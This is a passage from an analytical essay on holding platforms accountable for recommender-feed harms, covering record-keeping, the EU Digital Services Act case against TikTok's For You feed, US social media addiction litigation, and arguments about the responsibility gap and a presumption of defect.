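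Du and Chen haven't yet tested the system on physical robots or in commercial use, and it can't handle harm that builds up without a definite event. An operator of the video app could define twelve distressing videos in a row as an event, but the system couldn't handle a year of gradually worsening sleep.

### Objections to keeping records

Detailed logs can be expensive to store. Suppose the video app scores 500 candidate videos on ten predicted actions for every request, and each prediction takes 4 bytes. A billion requests a day would produce 20 terabytes of predictions daily. Keeping one request in 1,000 would reduce this to 20 gigabytes, enough to study averages, but the sample would probably miss the teenager's twelve videos.

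Cobbe and colleagues agree that recording everything is often impractical, and add that it can overwhelm investigators with material and expose private information. They recommend choosing records according to who is likely to need them. The app could keep full logs for a few months, or longer when someone complains. The record of the reply weight would need very little storage by comparison, apart from the old model and data.

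Companies also object that records would reveal trade secrets. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs address part of this objection, but an auditor has to read a rejected proposal to judge whether it was a serious alternative. The company could show it to the auditor in confidence, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that it is often hard to find an outsider whom both sides trust with such material.

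People may also write the records mainly to protect the company. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They suggest asking engineers to describe what they did instead of giving them boxes to tick. Copying test results and settings automatically from the company's systems would also help. A lawyer could still polish the stated reason for the new reply weight, but would find it harder to remove the rise in hostile posts from the record.

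Staff may avoid writing things down. A manager who expects a lawsuit might discuss a safety analyst's warning by phone and leave it out of the record. Singh and colleagues point out that records can also clear people by showing that they made the right decisions, although this motivates careful managers more than careless ones. A company could set its software to block any launch without a completed record, but that wouldn't make the record candid. Interviews can fill some of the gaps if auditors hold them soon enough.

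There is little evidence about how well companies keep such records. Raji and colleagues report that documents are sometimes scattered across teams or missing, and Cobbe and colleagues write that many organisations seem poorly prepared to disclose what the law requires. Neither group surveyed companies to measure how common these problems are.

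## Legal powers to obtain evidence, and who answers for the outcome

Outsiders can use a company's record of why it raised a ranking weight only if they can make the company hand it over. Regulators in the European Union can demand such records from the largest platforms, and people who sue a company in the United States can often get them before trial. These laws also determine how much of the causal chain from design choice to harm someone must prove before the company is held responsible.

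### What the Digital Services Act can compel

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to *Just One More Video…* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by three legal scholars. The table sets out what the Act would let people obtain if the video app were large enough for those duties to apply.

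| Article | Who gets what | What it could show about the video app |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Users get the main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | That viewing time counts for more than likes, but probably not the exact weights |
| 34 and 35 | Regulators get a yearly assessment of the service's risks and an account of its safeguards | Whether the company looked for runs of distressing videos, and what it did about them |
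| 37 | An independent auditor, paid by the company, gets data, access to premises and answers to questions | Whether the company met its duties that year |
| 40 | Regulators get data and explanations of how the algorithms work and how the company tested them; approved researchers get data on systemic risks | How many teenagers received such runs, and what the company's own tests found |
| 69 | Commission inspectors can enter premises, copy records and ask staff to explain the algorithms | Messages and documents that nobody volunteered |
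| 72 | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, and order the company to keep documents | How the ranking system works now, and records that might otherwise disappear |

Article 40's reference to testing is its most useful part for an auditor looking for causes. If the app once tried a lower weight on viewing time and measured the effect on teenagers, the regulator can ask for the result. Without such a test, the regulator can get data and an explanation but no measured effect.

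Companies must keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years. These documents include data on algorithm tests, according to the Act's preamble. However, the Act doesn't expressly require companies to keep a copy of every weekly model, so a complaint about one teenager's feed in January could come too late for anyone to rerun the model that produced it.

Researchers get less access than regulators. They need a national regulator's approval to obtain non-public data, and the regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Approved researchers could count runs of distressing videos across all teenage users instead of relying on volunteers, but they couldn't change the live feed for a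 random group.

The right to data doesn't guarantee that researchers can get it. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta were making it difficult for researchers to get even public data, according to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026).

### What the published audits and risk reports test

Platforms publish their risk assessments and audit reports every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews those available by 1 December and points out that they don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. The reports assess companies against the risks that the Act lists.

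An audit of this kind can work well when a breach is easy to observe. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So an auditor can find against the company that pays it. But anyone can see whether a site checks ages, while an auditor has to measure how often a feed shows teenagers several distressing videos in a row.

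TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can describe such a problem without measuring it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even if every video follows the rules. TikTok didn't rate this risk separately, but as part of a broader category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category's severity medium-high and its probability "likely", and judged the risk remaining after its safeguards to be medium.

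The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up series of similar videos. Isola notes that the report doesn't specify how much repetition the models allow. To support the medium rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by how their feeds changed.

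*Auditing Recommender Systems* warned in 2023 that the Act lacked concrete guidance for auditors and could encourage "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. The Commission adopted rules on audit methods later that year. The paper proposed starting from a scenario specific enough to test, such as a young adult in a personal crisis who sees too much self-harm material in a recommended timeline. The auditor then chooses a measurement, carries it out and reports it in enough detail for others to repeat it.

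In one possible scenario for TikTok, a 15-year-old watches five weight-loss videos and then marks three more as "not interested". Counting the weight-loss videos among the next 100 would test both the dispersion models and the "not interested" button.

### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed creates harmful "rabbit holes" because the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when they concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission provisionally considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

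*TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the alleged mechanism. If a user repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to the user's explicit choice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a feed gives each video one point per second of expected viewing and deducts 10 points if the user has marked its topic as "not interested". If a user has marked weight loss this way but is expected to watch a weight-loss video for 40 seconds, the video scores 30 and still ranks above a comedy clip that scores 25. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the button would record what the user wants on reflection, while viewing time would also include what they watch on impulse.

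The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and replies to several requests for information. It also reviewed published research and interviewed experts in recommender systems, psychology and psychiatry, according to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*. Outside researchers with test accounts could not have obtained the internal data and documents. But the Commission's announcement gives no figures for how many users receive these runs or how much a feed changes after someone presses the button, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

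TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok didn't identify a specific error in its statement. It could answer the claim about the button by publishing how many similar videos people receive after pressing it.

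The European Commission had issued separate preliminary findings on 6 February. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission objected that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. An EU official quoted in Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) said the February findings focused on features such as notifications, while the November findings were about the algorithm itself.

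Both sets of findings call for changes to TikTok's recommender, but they concern different outcomes: night-time use and a lack of variety in the videos shown. TikTok could fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, it could reduce night-time use and still show a teenager nothing but weight-loss videos.

Both sets remain preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence, reply in writing and propose changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By 24 November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaching the Act five times but had not fined it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

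The case could also end in a binding agreement. On 30 November the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding, after preliminary findings about how Facebook and Instagram handle complaints. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. Anyone can check that promise by counting clicks, but a promise to make rabbit holes less common would be enforceable only if it defined a rabbit hole and specified how to measure it.

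Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill, because TikTok can breach the Act by failing to assess a risk or by using ineffective safeguards. A final decision against TikTok therefore wouldn't establish how much harm the feed had done.

### Would removing viewing time work?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to use, according to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026).

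This would remove the signal that allegedly outweighs the button, but the Commission's account of the mechanism includes likes as well as viewing. In Le and colleagues' experiment, test accounts steered TikTok's feed by liking some videos and skipping others. A user who liked weight-loss videos could still receive a long run of them. Likes are also much rarer than views, so the model would have less data to learn from and would depend more on people who like videos often.

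If an order covered only the ranking score, TikTok could still launch whichever changes raised viewing time in tests, so the Commission would also need to see the company's rules for deciding what to launch and its test reports.

A randomised test would be the best way to choose a remedy. TikTok could give one group the current feed, another a feed that ignores viewing time, and a third the current feed with a "not interested" button that has much more effect. If the second and third groups received equally few runs of distressing videos, there would be little reason to prohibit the use of viewing time altogether.

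TikTok already has to offer a feed without personalisation, but a Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of its users choose it, as Infobae reports. Such low use suggests that an optional feed will protect few people unless TikTok makes it the default or much easier to find. It doesn't prove that the other users prefer the personalised feed, because some may not know about the alternative.

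### What a lawsuit can reach

In US civil cases, each side can require the other to produce relevant documents before trial, and can question the other's witnesses under oath. This process, called *discovery*, can uncover strategy papers, test results and messages that a company would not normally publish. Courts can keep some of this material confidential, so the public may not see everything the lawyers see.

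*K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first in a large group of social media addiction cases to reach a jury. The plaintiff said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a minor. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications, which they argued the companies knowingly designed to encourage excessive use, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

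Meta and Google relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what users post, and on the First Amendment's protection of speech. They have also pointed to their parental controls and screen-time tools, and argued that many things besides design affect how people behave online.

In 2026 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the jury also found they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". California requires such a finding before a jury can award punitive damages.

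Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June. She ruled that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*.

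In a case like this, evidence that a company set goals for engagement can show that a design was deliberate, but not that it changed how one person used the app. The company's own experiments would be better evidence of that change. A test might have found, for example, that switching off autoplay halved the time teenagers spent on the app after midnight. If managers saw that result and kept autoplay on, the test report would help to prove both autoplay's effect and their knowledge of it.

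A verdict is a poor substitute for an audit of each feature, because a jury can find that an app's design harmed someone without measuring how much of the harm came from recommendations and how much from notifications. Under California law, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct that was enough to produce the harm can meet that test even if another, independent cause would also have been enough. A court could therefore hold the video app responsible for a video that either of two retrieval routes would have delivered.

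*K.G.M.* may also help the teenager in the opening example less than it seems to. Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, but twelve self-harm videos are distressing because of their content, so the teenager's lawyers would have to argue that recommending the videos was the company's own act. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a feed selected by an algorithm is the platform's own expression. Hilbert reports that federal appeals courts remain split on the question.

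In June, more than 3,300 related cases were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader. The verdict doesn't bind juries in those cases, but it gives both sides a better idea of what a case might be worth.

### Can someone always trace the outcome to a human choice?

Even a court that has obtained every document has to decide whether anyone deserves blame for behaviour that nobody programmed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody does. People are normally responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can lack both knowledge and control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

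Hilbert, who also led the meta-analysis of 151 audits, takes the opposite view in an October 2026 article in *PNAS*. He argues that people make intentional choices at every stage of a machine-learning system, so its output can always be traced to them. He divides these choices into five layers, which the table applies to the video app.

| Layer | What people decide | Example at the video app |
|---|---|---|
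| 0. Objective function | What the system optimises | Train the feed to maximise viewing time |
| 1. Training | Which data, model and feedback to use | Learn from teenagers' viewing histories |
| 2. Deployment | Who can use it, with which safeguards and warnings | Offer the feed to 13-year-olds with a weak filter |
| 3. Use | What to ask for or do | Watch a sad video to the end |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to look for harm and correct it | Act on complaints, or ignore them |

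At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice can be attributed to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility the party should bear. People can be responsible for the twelve videos without intending them if their deliberate decisions made that kind of outcome a foreseeable risk. Someone who wanted the outcome is more culpable than someone who carelessly overlooked the risk.

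Hilbert's comparison with a die works as a reply to Matthias, whom he doesn't discuss. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds, even though they can't predict any single roll. Suppose harm occurs whenever someone rolls the same number five times in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is about 0.08%. (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is roughly the chance for one number fixed in advance.) If 10 million people each roll five times, about 7,700 will get such a run. The maker can predict roughly that total without knowing who those people will be.

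This is a good answer to the argument that unpredictable outputs excuse the designer, but it is less convincing when designers don't know the odds either. Because of underspecification, a company can't work out from its objective function how often a trained model will show distressing videos. But it can usually test the model before launch and monitor it afterwards. The remaining responsibility gap is smaller than the one Matthias described, because it covers only harms that no reasonable test would have revealed.

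The more serious objection is that tracing an outcome to a choice doesn't show that the choice was blameworthy. Somebody chose the objective function of every machine-learning system, including the harmless ones. To decide whether the developers of the healthcare algorithm were at fault for predicting costs, a court would need to know whether they should have foreseen the racial bias and could have tested for it.

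Hilbert partly accepts this, because he grades responsibility by what each party knew or should have known. The dispute is then about how broadly to describe the foreseeable harm. Any video company can foresee that some videos will upset some users, but not that a particular girl will receive twelve self-harm videos on a particular evening. A useful description falls between these, such as that some teenagers will receive long runs of self-harm videos. Lawyers on each side will have reason to argue for a broader or narrower one.

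The layers also make it easy to overlook the launch rule. Hilbert suggests asking "What's the function?", but an auditor using his framework should also ask how the company chooses between versions. The layers do not solve the problem of many hands either, since several people can share responsibility for one layer.

Hilbert discloses that he has given expert evidence in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer whose firm represents people suing these companies. These ties are a reason for caution about his claim that courts are converging on one answer, though they don't undermine his reasoning. He bases the claim mainly on four cases, and the companies that lost one of them expect to win on appeal.

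### The argument that a feed is speech

A company could admit that it chose the objective and still argue that a US court can't punish it for the results, because selecting and ordering posts is protected speech. Supporters of this view compare a platform to a newspaper editor and add that users have a right to receive information. If they are right, a government order to stop using viewing time to rank posts might be as hard to defend as an order telling a newspaper how to choose its front page.

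Hilbert replies with "speech certainty", an idea from the legal scholars Austin and Levy. Speakers know what they are saying when they say it, but engineers don't know what a trained model will produce for each user. He therefore treats rules about objectives and training as rules about conduct.

This seems to conflict with his claim that every output reflects human intention. Hilbert answers by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A company can intend its feed to hold people's attention, which may be enough to make it liable for harm, without intending to communicate anything through a particular video. The distinction is plausible for a feed that ranks content only by viewing time. It is weaker for a company that deliberately promotes reliable news or demotes hostile posts, because those choices express a view about what people should see.

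The US Supreme Court left this question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority held the view that a platform is engaging in expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed, but it expressly did not decide whether this is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. People suing platforms face a further difficulty after *Anderson*. That ruling removes Section 230 protection on the ground that the feed is the platform's own expression, and platforms could use the same reasoning to support a First Amendment defence.

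### Does presuming a defect solve the problem of proof?

Hilbert acknowledges that a harmed user usually can't show which part of a huge model was at fault. He proposes a *rebuttable presumption* of defect. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, a court would assume that the system is defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

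The table compares this with an ordinary negligence claim against the video app.

| What is in dispute | Who must prove it now | Who would have to prove it under the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| The feed contributed to the teenager's illness | The teenager | The teenager |
| This kind of harm was foreseeable | The teenager | The teenager |
| The company failed to take adequate care | The teenager | The company must show that it did take care |
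| A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The teenager | The company must show that none would |

The change makes good sense for the last two rows, because only the company can retrain the model for a different objective or compare two ranking weights on live users. The company would also have a reason to keep records, since a manager who discussed a safety analyst's warning only by phone would leave it with less evidence that it had acted carefully. If it had never tested an alternative, it would struggle to prove that none would have worked.

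Even with the presumption, a court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative. Most courts would probably accept the friends-only version of the reply weight in the invented record as reasonable. A chronological feed might avoid even more hostility but lose many users. The court would have to choose a baseline and decide how much commercial loss a company should accept to prevent a given amount of harm.

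The first row is a bigger problem. The presumption applies only after the teenager has shown that the feed caused the harm, and that can be impossible even with excellent evidence. Suppose a perfect experiment found that 20 in every 10,000 teenagers develop an eating disorder without the personalised feed and 26 do with it. If the feed only adds cases, it caused six of the 26, so the chance that it caused any one of them is

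(26 − 20) / 26 ≈ 23%.

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm. All 26 teenagers would therefore lose without evidence that sets one apart from the others, even though the feed had made six of them ill. A personal history might help, for example by showing that a teenager had no symptoms before the run of videos began. Otherwise, the average claimant could win only if the feed had more than doubled the risk of illness.

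Hilbert's presumption therefore solves part of the problem but leaves the hardest part unsolved. Presuming that the feed caused the illness would help the six, but it would also make the company compensate the 20 who would have become ill anyway, unless the company could identify them.

Hilbert also discusses compensation funds, which could avoid this difficulty. The US vaccine injury programme raises money through a tax on each dose, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for social media could pay people quickly without anyone having to establish which design choice was responsible. But a regulator therefore couldn't tell from the payments whether to change the objective, the filter or the notifications, and would still have to demand experiments that could show this.
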